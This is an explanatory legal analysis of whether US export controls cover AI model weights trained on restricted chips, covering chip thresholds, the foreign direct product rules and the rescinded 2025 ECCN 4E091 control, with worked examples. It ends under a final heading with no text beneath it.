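# Export controls on AI models trained with restricted chips: when the model itself is controlled

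## How US export controls work, and what training a model produces

The United States requires a license to export the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and a number of other countries. Companies use those chips to train AI models. Training produces a computer file that its owner can copy and send abroad over a network. US law treats the chip and the file separately, so a rule about one does not automatically apply to the other. In January 2025 the government wrote a control on such files, listed as ECCN 4E091, but it never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

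Most of the relevant law is in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology that are civilian or dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department administers separate rules that cover most weapons.

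### What the EAR covers, and what counts as an export

The EAR applies to "items", a term that covers physical goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means only information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing recipe. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the rules that defines what they cover.

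An item is "subject to the EAR" when it falls within US export jurisdiction. This includes everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it is, with a few exclusions such as published information and software. It also includes foreign-made items that contain more than a small share of controlled US content or that were made with particular US technology, software or equipment. Lawyers call the provisions covering items made with US technology, software or equipment foreign direct product rules. BIS warns that people often confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a license. An item needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one.

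An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including emailing a file abroad. A reexport is sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, such as when a data center in Malaysia sells its servers to another company there.

A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person, broadly someone with neither US citizenship nor permanent residence. The rules treat the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence, even though nothing crosses a border. Showing the material to a foreign colleague, or discussing it with them, can be enough. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a machine runs.

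Two further provisions matter for files. A company can keep unclassified software or technology on a foreign server without this counting as an export if the data stay encrypted from end to end to a set standard and the company does not deliberately store them in Country Group D:5. That group is the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Anyone who shares a password knowing that it will release software to someone without a required authorization needs the same permission as for sending the software itself.

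### The order of questions

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does. The regulations address these facts in a fixed order, which BIS's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026) shows on one page.

The exporter first checks whether the item is subject to the EAR. If it is not, the inquiry normally stops, with one exception: US persons must still check a prohibition on supporting weapons proliferation, even when the software they are sending is publicly available.

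The next step is to classify the item. The Commerce Control List has an entry for each kind of item that BIS has singled out, and each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) whose first two characters describe the item. In 3A090, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 4E091, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but has no entry is classified as EAR99. Exporters classify their own products. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but an honest mistake in classification does not excuse exporting without a required license.

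If an item has an entry, the exporter then looks up the destination. Most entries give reasons for control, such as national security, and a table called the Country Chart shows which countries require a license for each reason. Some entries, including the one for advanced chips, list their destinations directly.

Even for an EAR99 item, the exporter has to check the recipient and the use, because either can restrict the export. Of the EAR's ten general prohibitions, the first three mainly concern listed items, and the other seven apply to everything subject to the EAR, listed or not. Those seven cover, among other things, dealings with people whom BIS has barred from exporting, sales for forbidden uses or to forbidden users, and shipments to embargoed countries. General Prohibition 10 forbids proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Lawyers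 use the term "catch-all control" for a license requirement that applies to an unlisted item when the exporter knows of a forbidden use or user.

If a license requirement applies, the exporter checks for a license exception, which is a standing permission for a defined kind of transaction. Exceptions generally do not override the seven prohibitions on users, uses and conduct. If no exception is available, the exporter applies to BIS for a license. BIS weighs each application on its facts for some destinations, but for others it starts from a presumption of denial, which can make the license requirement close to a ban.

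### Controlled chips and how BIS measures them

"Controlled chips" here means advanced computing chips, and computers containing them, that the control list covers mainly under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090. BIS draws the line by performance and not by brand. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows:

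TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. Neural network computation consists mostly of this step. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. In practice, one can therefore multiply the operations per second on a datasheet by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number being multiplied.

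Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, not counting a shortcut that lets it skip zeros. Half of that is about 494.5 MacTOPS, which gives

2 × 494.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the chip works about twice as fast, and the score is the same. The score includes bit length so that a manufacturer cannot lower it by quoting the speed for longer numbers.

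Paragraph .a of ECCN 3A090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from many small, dense chips. Paragraph .b covers a band of weaker data-center chips, and paragraph .c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers are outside .a and .b.

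These thresholds appear to be current. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule that BIS issued in November 2026, reports changes to destinations, end uses and the duties of chip factories, but none to the TPP limits. A higher figure, 21,000, has circulated since January 2026, but it is used to determine which controlled chips can get a more favorable review when the buyer is in China or Macau.

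A seller in California who wants to send H200s to a data center in Shanghai, for example, must apply for a license. The EAR applies because the chips are in the United States, and their entry, 3A090.a, requires a license for China. An exception for chips of this power that the maker did not design or market for data centers may cover a gaming card, but it does not cover the H200. Until recently, BIS would have presumed denial. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now decides case by case for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it names the H200 as an example. Among other conditions, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received.

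### What goes into training and what comes out

BIS described how models are trained in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also created ECCN 4E091. A model is a program made up of a long series of mathematical operations. Developers first design the operations and their arrangement, called the model's architecture, and write it as code. At this stage the program runs, but its output is largely meaningless. The developers then feed it large quantities of data while an optimization procedure scores the outputs and adjusts the model weights, which are the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. After enough adjustments, the program produces useful text, code or images.

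Training uses chips, code and data to produce weights. The most advanced models need large clusters of controlled chips, but the chips are tools, and no part of them ends up in the file of weights. BIS regarded the weights as the valuable part. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, a competitor may find it much easier to reverse engineer them than to train new weights.

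The debate over AI exports is full of references to "algorithms", and the word is loose enough to cause real mistakes. BIS used it in 2025 for the optimization procedures that adjust the weights. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule of November 2026, includes "algorithmic theft" in a list of threats. In arguments about exporting an AI system, "the algorithm" can mean any of four things:

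- The architecture, which is a design. A developer can describe it in a published paper, and many have.
- The training code, which people write and can read. It is source code, so showing it to a foreign colleague in California can be a deemed export if the code is subject to the EAR.
- The weights, a file of numbers that can run to hundreds of gigabytes. With the weights and some fairly ordinary supporting software, a recipient can run the model on their own machines, and can alter it.
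- Hosted access, meaning use of a finished model over a network. The user sends questions and receives answers, and the weights stay on the provider's servers.

Of these, only the weights are, in the everyday sense, a direct product of the chips. Engineers design the architecture and write the code before training begins, and hosted access is a service built on the weights afterwards. Hosted access also differs from remote computing, in which a customer rents chips in someone else's data center and can train its own model there.

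Model weights are hard to control, and governments turned to chips first. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives the usual reasons for focusing on computing power. Large training runs are detectable because they need physical facilities and a great deal of electricity, governments can keep advanced chips from buyers, and computing power can be measured in operations per second. Few of these advantages apply to a file of weights once a copy has left the developer's premises. Ansari also cautions that the chip rules depend on someone being able to check where chips go and who uses them after the sale, but provide no means of doing so.

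### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the thresholds a year later. From 17 November 2023, the license requirement also applied to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever they operated, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). BIS began controlling high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

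The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a license to export controlled chips to any country and adding the control on certain model weights. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations. A year later it had to remind exporters that the older chip rules still applied, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS eased the controls on the H200 in January 2026. On 19 November 2026 it issued a rule formally rescinding most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. The November rule also extended chip licensing to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, and restricted chips for data centers that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. It uses the term "Super Intelligence"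 (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", in line with Executive Order 14434.

Apart from the short-lived entry for weights, these rules govern who may buy hardware, where it may go and who may use it. None of the chip entries describe a model trained on H200s. Do US export controls apply to that model because it was trained on those chips, or only if another rule covers the model itself?

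## Whether a controlled chip makes its output controlled under the ordinary rules

Under the ordinary rules, training a model on controlled chips does not by itself make the model controlled. US jurisdiction over an item depends on where it is, where it originated, what US content it contains, and what US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. Only the last of these could make a model controlled because of the chips it was trained on. That would depend on an untested reading of the rules, and it would matter mainly for sales involving certain blacklisted organizations or Chinese supercomputers.

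BIS's *Part 734* sets out these grounds. A model that falls under any one of them is subject to the EAR, though sending it abroad may not require a license.

### Are weights an "item" at all?

Model weights do not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of item, which are physical goods, software and technology. They do not look much like software, because nobody wrote them and they contain no instructions. They are not a blueprint or a recipe either. Since information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, a lawyer could argue that weights are plain data, like a table of temperatures, and that the regulations do not apply to them.

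BIS has never accepted the argument that weights are plain data and therefore not an item. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS described AI models as "software programs" but placed its control on weights among the technology entries of the control list. The two choices are hard to reconcile, but either one makes weights an item, so the argument would probably fail in practice.

Whether weights count as software or technology matters for a developer's own staff, because the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. If weights are technology rather than something like object code, letting an Indian engineer on a work visa handle them in San Francisco counts as an export to India. The distinction has little effect while weights need no license for India, but it would matter as soon as BIS listed them again.

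A company cannot settle the question of jurisdiction by asking BIS for a classification. Under Part 734, nobody may rely on a BIS classification or advisory opinion as a finding that an item is subject to the EAR.

### Models in the United States and models of US origin

Weights on a server in Virginia are subject to the EAR because they are in the United States, regardless of who trained them or which chips they used. A French company that trains a model on rented H200s in Virginia and downloads the weights to Paris has exported them from the United States, as it would have if it had used old gaming cards.

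In January 2009 BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert. The rule of November 2026 narrows that position for some data centers. The older opinions concerned the rental service, not the file that a customer takes away, which is a separate item.

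Items of US origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they go. If a US company trains a model in Texas and keeps a copy in Frankfurt, sending that copy on to Dubai is a reexport. Part 734 gives no test for the origin of software, so the origin of some models is unclear. If engineers in California write the code and start the training run on chips in Norway, the weights are created in Norway, but nearly all the skill that produced them comes from California. A cautious company would treat the model as US-origin.

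Training a model on an American chip seems very unlikely to make the model US-origin. BIS has written separate, narrower rules for foreign goods made with US equipment, and it would not need them if using US equipment were enough to give a product US origin.

### Foreign models with US content

Foreign-made software is subject to the EAR if it contains more than a minimal ("de minimis") share of controlled US-origin software. The limit is 25 percent of the software's value for most destinations and 10 percent for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and Cuba.

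Chips don't count toward this percentage, because for foreign software only the US software mixed into it counts, and the chips stay in the data center. The November rule disregards the minimal-share limits for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, but as Morrison Foerster explains, that provision applies to US-origin chips built into foreign-made equipment. It does not extend to what the equipment computes.

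This test could matter for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Say a company in Singapore obtains closed weights from a US developer, trains them on its own data and sells the result. Most of the value may still come from the US original. But US content counts as controlled only if it would need a license when sent to the same destination on its own. With ECCN 4E091 gone, ordinary weights need no license for most countries, so the controlled share for those countries is usually zero too. For Cuba, where BIS requires a license for nearly everything, the share could be well over 10 percent.

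The seller has to calculate the percentage from market prices, comparable sales or production costs, and keep a record of the method. Closed weights rarely have a market price, because developers seldom sell them. Light fine-tuning also may not turn a US-origin model into a foreign-made one. If it does not, the model is subject to the EAR as a US-origin item, whatever the percentage.

### Direct products of technology and software

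The foreign direct product rules are the most plausible basis for controlling a model because it was trained on a controlled chip. Each rule can cover a foreign-made item that is the "direct product" of specified technology or software. It can also cover an item made by a plant, or by a major component of a plant, that is itself such a direct product.

The EAR defines a direct product as the "immediate product (including processes and services)" of using technology or software, a definition BIS repeats in *reexports and offshore transactions*. BIS lists a chip as a commodity, not as technology or software, so model weights cannot be the direct product of an H200. The weights cannot be the direct product of Nvidia's chip designs either. Those designs are technology, but their immediate product is the chip.

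Training also uses a lot of software, including the libraries that divide the work among thousands of chips. Weights look much more like the direct product of that software. But each rule counts only software that is subject to the EAR and falls under one of the entries that rule names. Most of those entries cover software for designing, making or using electronics, computers and telecommunications equipment. A few cover encryption software, which protects data during a training run but does not produce the weights. A foreign developer should still check the classification of its training software, because one listed program that directly generated the weights could be enough to bring them under a rule.

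### Can a data center be a "plant"?

The wording on plants gives more support for treating the output as controlled. A "major component" of a plant is equipment essential to producing an item, including testing equipment. In a rule clarifying these provisions, BIS (2022) explained that it regards equipment involved in any stage of production as essential. BIS has not defined "plant" in the direct product rules.

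Someone could therefore argue that foreign-trained weights fall under the EAR because a data center used for training is a plant, its product is a file of weights, and the chips are essential equipment. Nvidia designs the chips in the United States with technology listed under ECCN 3E001, which several of the direct product rules name, so the chips would be the direct product of US technology. The weights would then be the product of a major component that meets the test.

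Changes in the regulations help this argument. The current text refers to "products" rather than the "commodities" made by a plant in the 2019 text (BIS 2019), a word that leaves out software and technology. In its 2020 guidance, *General Prohibition No. 3*, BIS treated a semiconductor design as a foreign-produced item, so an item need not be physical. BIS's special rule for weights, which it has now removed, also treated controlled chips as a plant or a major component of one.

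There are good reasons to doubt that a data center is a "plant" and that a model trained there is its product. In ordinary speech, a plant is a factory. The EAR also separates "production", meaning manufacturing and related stages, from "development", the design work that comes before it, and training a model looks closer to development. And if a data center were a plant whenever it computed something, every weather forecast and film frame computed there would also be its product, which would be a strange result.

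BIS called its 2025 control on weights new, which suggests that it did not think existing rules already controlled them. This evidence is limited because the 2025 control applied worldwide, while most of the ordinary rules apply only to particular customers or destinations. BIS would have needed a new rule even if the old ones covered a few sales.

Lawyers do not seem to have assumed that restrictions on a chip pass to its output. In *Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, 2025), the law firm Sheppard Mullin concluded that, without the AI Diffusion Rule, owners could use lawfully obtained chips for any purpose. The article was about renting computing power, and BIS has since restricted some of these rentals, but the firm's reasoning is hard to reconcile with an unstated control on everything the chips produce.

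A data center is probably not a plant under these rules, although the text does not exclude it. BIS could act without a new regulation, because Part 734 allows it to notify a company individually that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR under the direct product rules and that a license requirement applies.

### Which direct product rules have room for a model

Even if a data center is a plant, a model is covered only if it also fits the other terms of a particular rule. The obvious candidate is the advanced computing rule in § 734.9(h), which BIS wrote for AI chips. Its products are:

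- chips and computers listed under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090
- the technology for those chips and computers, listed under 3E001 and 4E001
- chips, computers, assemblies and components in seven related entries, such as 4A003.z and 5A992.z.

The list includes no models. The rule applies to shipments anywhere in the world, and the November rule did not change that scope, according to Morrison Foerster. But the rule makes only the foreign-made chips subject to the EAR, not the output they compute.

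The table compares this rule with the others in § 734.9. An "unlisted model" is one that matches no entry on the control list.

| Direct product rule | Foreign-made items it can cover | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items listed for national security reasons | Not covered |
| Satellite and military items | Items in the matching control list entries | Not covered |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Any item | Covered only if listed software or technology directly produced it, or a data center is a plant |
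| Entity List, footnote 5, and chipmaking equipment | Specified chipmaking equipment | Not covered |
| Russia, Belarus and occupied Crimea | Listed items, and items named in two supplements | Not covered unless named |
| Entity List, footnote 3 (Russian and Belarusian military and procurement organizations) | Any item | Same as for footnotes 1 and 4 |
| Advanced computing | Controlled chips and computers, and technology for them | Not covered |
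| Supercomputers in China or Macau | Any item | Same as for footnotes 1 and 4 |
| Iran | Items listed in Categories 3 to 9, and items named in one supplement | Not covered unless named |

Four of these rules have no product list that would exclude a model. One is the supercomputer rule. The other three depend on footnotes in the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive some or all US-controlled items. Footnote 1 mainly marks Huawei and its affiliates, footnote 3 marks Russian and Belarusian military and procurement organizations, and footnote 4 marks Chinese organizations involved in supercomputing and advanced chips. BIS gives the product as "any item" in its summary of the footnote 4 rule.

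The footnote rules apply when the seller knows that a marked organization is a party to the transaction, or that the item will help develop or produce equipment that such an organization makes or buys. A sale of weights to a footnote 4 company would clearly meet this part of the test, but it is uncertain whether the weights came from the kind of software or plant the rules cover.

BIS also extended these rules to companies at least half owned by listed organizations, but then suspended the extension. In November, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary does not trigger the footnote rules merely because of who owns it.

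The supercomputer rule is harder to apply to weights. It covers items that the seller knows someone will use in the design, production, operation or maintenance of a supercomputer in China or Macau, or to develop or produce parts for one. Running a chatbot on such a machine is a use of the supercomputer, but calling the chatbot an item used to operate it would be a strained reading of the rule. A model that schedules the machine's work, controls its cooling or helps engineers design its processors fits the rule better.

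### Entries that cover a model by its function

A model trained in the United States is subject to the EAR, but whether it needs a license depends on the control list. Without ECCN 4E091, a general-purpose model appears to match no restrictive entry and would be EAR99. Its developer could then send the weights to most countries without a license, and even to an ordinary commercial buyer in China, as long as no catch-all control applies and BIS has not sent the developer a letter requiring a license. A model does not fall under the software entries for a controlled chip just because it runs on that chip, since those entries cover software for developing or producing the chip.

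Some entries do cover software because of what it does. One of them dealt directly with neural networks. In January 2020 BIS (2020) created ECCN 0D521 for certain software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geospatial imagery, and required a license to send it anywhere except Canada. The full text in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* covers software designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of network suited to images. The software has to do four things:

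1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. Adjust the scale, color and rotation of the positive examples to reduce variation between them.
3. Train the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in imagery by matching rotational patterns.

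The entry had no chip or computing threshold, so software that met the description needed a license whether it ran on a laptop or a cluster of Nvidia chips. The entry was also narrow. According to the law firm WSGR, software that failed any one of the four tests was probably outside it, although separate programs that passed all four when combined were probably inside. A file of weights alone would not have met the description because it has no graphical interface.

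The control was temporary from the start. BIS uses the 0Y521 series, which includes 0D521, to restrict an item quickly while it decides on a permanent classification. Each listing lasts a year unless extended. BIS initially planned to propose the software for control by a multilateral group such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate their export lists (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). In January 2022, BIS gave the listing its second one-year extension (BIS, 2022). Any further extension required the BIS under secretary to find that it was in the interest of national security or foreign policy (Export Compliance Daily, 2022).

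The amendment history shows no later extension. The regulations still contained the entry in June 2026, but with 6 January 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99. The control therefore seems to have lapsed on that date, though someone reading the entry today could easily take it for current law.

Other entries that depend on function still apply. ECCN 4D004, for example, covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver certain hacking tools. A model built for that purpose might fall under it, but a general model that is good at hacking probably would not, because the entry requires the software to be "specially designed" for that purpose. A model built specifically to design controlled chips might also fall under the chip software entries.

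Training data may also affect whether a model is controlled. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that AI systems are distinctive for what they learn, that their hardware and software are largely familiar, and that export controls should focus on training data. It notes that the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers, may already cover some military data. If a model could reproduce such data, the State Department's rules might apply to it instead of the EAR, whatever chips its developer had used.

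### An example: a model trained in Malaysia

Suppose a Japanese company trains a closed model in Malaysia on H200s that it obtained lawfully. Training takes 5 × 10^25 operations, or about three months on 16,000 of the chips running at an average of 40 percent of their peak speed. That is half the 10^26 threshold in the 2025 control on weights, so the control would not have covered this model even if BIS had enforced it. The company then sends the weights to a hospital group in India.

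The weights have never been in the United States. The developer is Japanese, its engineers worked in Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur, and they started from a published architecture, so the model is not of US origin. The file contains no controlled US software. The advanced computing rule does not list models, and the hospital group has no connection to the Entity List or a Chinese supercomputer. The weights are therefore not subject to the EAR, and the company needs no US license to send them.

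The chips are subject to license requirements that do not apply to the weights. Since November 2026, shipping more H200s to this company in Malaysia has required a US license, because the company is not headquartered in the United States. Selling the H200s it already has to another Malaysian company could also require a license.

Small changes in the facts can alter the answer. If the engineers had started from the closed weights of a US developer, the company would have to ask whether its version was still a US-origin item. If the company sent the Indian customer a backup copy stored in Oregon, the transfer would be an export from the United States, though it probably wouldn't need a license.

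A sale to a Chinese supercomputing institute marked with footnote 4 on the Entity List would be more difficult. If the company sent the weights directly from Malaysia, it would need a US license only if its training software was of the listed kind or the data center counted as a plant. If it sent them from the backup in Oregon, neither condition would matter. The file would be subject to the EAR because it was in the United States, and the institute's listing would normally require a license.

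## The 2025 control on model weights and its foreign direct product rule

Under the ordinary rules, the Japanese company's model stays outside US jurisdiction even though the EAR covers every chip the company used to train it. In January 2025 BIS tried to change this for the most advanced closed models. Its AI Diffusion Rule put their weights on the control list as ECCN 4E091 and added § 734.9(l), a foreign direct product rule that brought such weights under the EAR if a developer abroad had produced them on controlled chips. No other US regulation has made a model's legal status depend on the chips that trained it. BIS never enforced the control and has since repealed it, but a future rule could reuse most of its text.

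### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry controlled the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". BIS defined parameters as any values a model learns in training, such as weights and biases. The count of operations included the initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the training data. The entry excluded published weights, lightly modified versions of them, and the weights of closed models less capable than the best published model.

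A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the threshold. Training a language model takes roughly

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the word fragments that the model reads in training. A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use.

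Later training also counted, so a model could exceed the threshold after its initial training. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to improve it a year later, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would have exceeded the threshold, although neither stage did alone.

Reinforcement learning makes the count less certain. The model attempts a problem many times, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts can take more computation than adjusting the weights. Most engineers would call both steps training, but a developer could have argued that the attempts were training data and that producing them was "collection". BIS did not address this point when it explained the entry.

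### License requirements and the favored countries

Exporters would have needed a license to send these weights to any country, including Canada and the United Kingdom. The requirement also applied to reexports and to transfers within a foreign country. BIS gave regional stability as the reason for the worldwide control and added an anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

BIS would have used a list of 18 favored foreign destinations to decide how to treat an application. Ten were members of the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. The others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The United States was also on the list, which helped US companies with offices or servers elsewhere.

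BIS described its review policy in three slightly inconsistent ways. In one part of its explanation of the rule, it said it would presume denial for every application. Later it said it would presume denial only for destinations off the list and would presume approval for those on it. The regulation, § 742.6(b)(14), based the presumption of denial on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters, and did not mention approval. The regulation's wording would normally prevail, so the Paris office of an Indian company would have faced a presumption of denial even though France was on the list.

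Many transfers would not have needed an application at all. License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) was the only exception available for ECCN 4E091, and it allowed a transfer of weights on these conditions:

- The recipient, along with any ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a listed destination.
- The recipient was not located in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
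- The recipient would store the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines, which BIS had written for large data centers.

A US developer could therefore have kept its weights on its own servers in Brazil, if the servers were secure enough. A French bank could have received the weights at its São Paulo branch, but a Brazilian bank could not have used the exception, even for a branch in Paris. BIS wanted US developers to be able to store models abroad because it thought they might need to in order to serve foreign customers well.

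BIS also exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or another listed destination. The exemption depended on the employer, whatever the employee's nationality. An Indian or Chinese engineer on the staff of a San Francisco developer could have worked with the weights without a license, but a visiting researcher employed by a university in Delhi probably could not have. Without the exemption, US developers might have needed licenses for a large part of their research staff.

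### How § 734.9(l) applied to foreign models

ECCN 4E091 did not mention chips. Weights made in the United States are subject to the EAR in any case, so a US developer would have needed a license or an exception to send listed weights abroad whichever chips it had used. The chips mattered only when the developer had produced the weights outside the United States. Under § 734.9(l), foreign-made weights were subject to the EAR if all of the following were true:

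1. The weights matched ECCN 4E091.
2. A complete plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced them.
3. That plant or component was in ECCN 3A090, ECCN 4A090 or one of seven related entries for chips, computers and other equipment.
4. That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR.

The rule applied to weights sent anywhere in the world, regardless of where the chip came from, as long as the EAR covered the chip.

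Other direct product rules also mention plants and major components, but it is doubtful whether they cover a data center. BIS removed that doubt for this rule by stating that it considered the chips, servers and other electronic equipment in the listed entries to be major components of a plant, because they are critical to producing the weights. In effect, the rule treated the data center as a factory, the chips as its machinery and the weights as its product.

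BIS avoided turning everything a data center computes into a factory product by limiting § 734.9(l) to weights that matched ECCN 4E091.

The rule also used a simpler test for the equipment. The ordinary rules require showing that the plant or component is a direct product of particular US technology or software, while § 734.9(l) required only that the chip be in a listed entry and subject to the EAR. The developer's supplier would usually know both facts.

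Many advanced AI chips are foreign-made, mostly in Taiwan, and fall under the EAR through the advanced computing rule in § 734.9(h). A model trained in Malaysia on such chips would have come under US jurisdiction through two direct product rules. The chip was subject to the EAR because of the US technology or software used to make it, and the weights were then subject to the EAR under § 734.9(l) because they were trained on that chip. The AI Diffusion Rule widened § 734.9(h), which had applied to shipments to certain groups of countries, to cover shipments anywhere. Before that change, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to Norway might have been outside the EAR, in which case § 734.9(l) could not have covered a model trained on it.

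BIS did not say how much of the training had to take place on listed chips. If a developer had done 95 percent of the training on chips outside the EAR and the rest on H200s, the model would probably still have been subject to the EAR, because BIS said in 2022 that it regards equipment used at any stage of production as essential. A developer could reasonably have disputed this.

### Fine-tuning and other later changes

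Under a note to § 734.9(l), foreign-made weights stayed within ECCN 4E091 after further training or modification "such as fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". BIS explained that using unlisted hardware for the later work would not change whether the model was subject to the EAR, so a developer could not escape the rule by moving a finished model to other machines and training it a little more.

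Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller file is a little less accurate and contains different numbers from the original. Without the note, a lawyer could have argued that it was a new item made on the computer that did the conversion.

The note did not cover the reverse order, in which a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on chips outside the EAR and then fine-tunes it briefly on H200s. The final file would match ECCN 4E091, and listed chips would have produced it in its final form. On a plain reading, the brief fine-tuning would have brought the whole model under US jurisdiction.

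The rule probably had a gap for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. This can pass on much of the existing model's ability at a far lower cost. The new model has its own weights, so it is hard to call it a modified version of the old one. If its own training took 10^25 operations, it would have been well below the threshold, and the operations used to train the original did not obviously count. The gap matters for security because a company can distill a model through hosted access without holding its weights.

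### What red flag 28 asked of cloud providers

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter should look into before going ahead with a transaction. A company that ignores one risks being found to have known of a violation. The AI Diffusion Rule added red flag 28, which concerned companies that rent out computing power.

The warning sign was a request for help with training a model covered by ECCN 4E091 from a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed destinations. BIS was particularly concerned about US subsidiaries of foreign companies. For example, a US cloud provider could train a model in Ohio for the American subsidiary of an Indian company and hand over the weights without exporting anything, but the subsidiary could then quickly send them to its parent. BIS saw a "substantial risk" of such transfers and warned that the provider might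 then have aided and abetted a violation.

Under red flag 28, the provider could still train the model but was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for any required license or tell the customer to get one before exporting.

The definition of a controlled model in ECCN 4E091 also restricted some data centers, even if no one exported the weights. A company that bought advanced chips under License Exception AIA had to certify that it would not, without permission from BIS, rent them to customers based outside the listed destinations to train a model covered by the entry.

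### Three models compared

The Japanese company in Malaysia trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations, or about three months on 16,000 H200s. If it now trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations at the same efficiency, it would need about 64,000 H200s for three months. This example assumes that no published model is as capable, so the exclusions do not apply. The table shows what the 2025 control, if BIS had enforced it, would have meant for a sale of the weights from Malaysia to the hospital group in India.

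| Training operations | Chips | Matches ECCN 4E091 | Subject to the EAR under § 734.9(l) | US license for the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | H200s | Yes | Yes | Required, with a presumption of denial |
| 2 × 10^26 | Chips not subject to the EAR | Yes | No | Not required |
| 5 × 10^25 | H200s | No | No | Not required |

US law would have applied to the large model trained on H200s well before the sale, because copying the weights from Malaysia to the company's own servers in Tokyo would have been a reexport. License Exception AIA would have allowed the copy because the company is Japanese, but only if the servers met the US security guidelines. The exception would also have covered a sale to a German hospital group, even if the group kept the weights at a clinic in India.

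The same model trained on chips outside the EAR still fits the description in ECCN 4E091, but that entry controls only items subject to the EAR. If the company stored a backup in Oregon and sent that copy to the Indian customer, it would be exporting the weights from the United States and would need a license. The company would also have had trouble finding chips outside the EAR. BIS believed that no one could train at this scale without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

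The smaller model is below the threshold, so the chips used to train it make no difference. It would have stayed outside the control until further training doubled its total compute.

### Why BIS controlled weights, and why it measured operations

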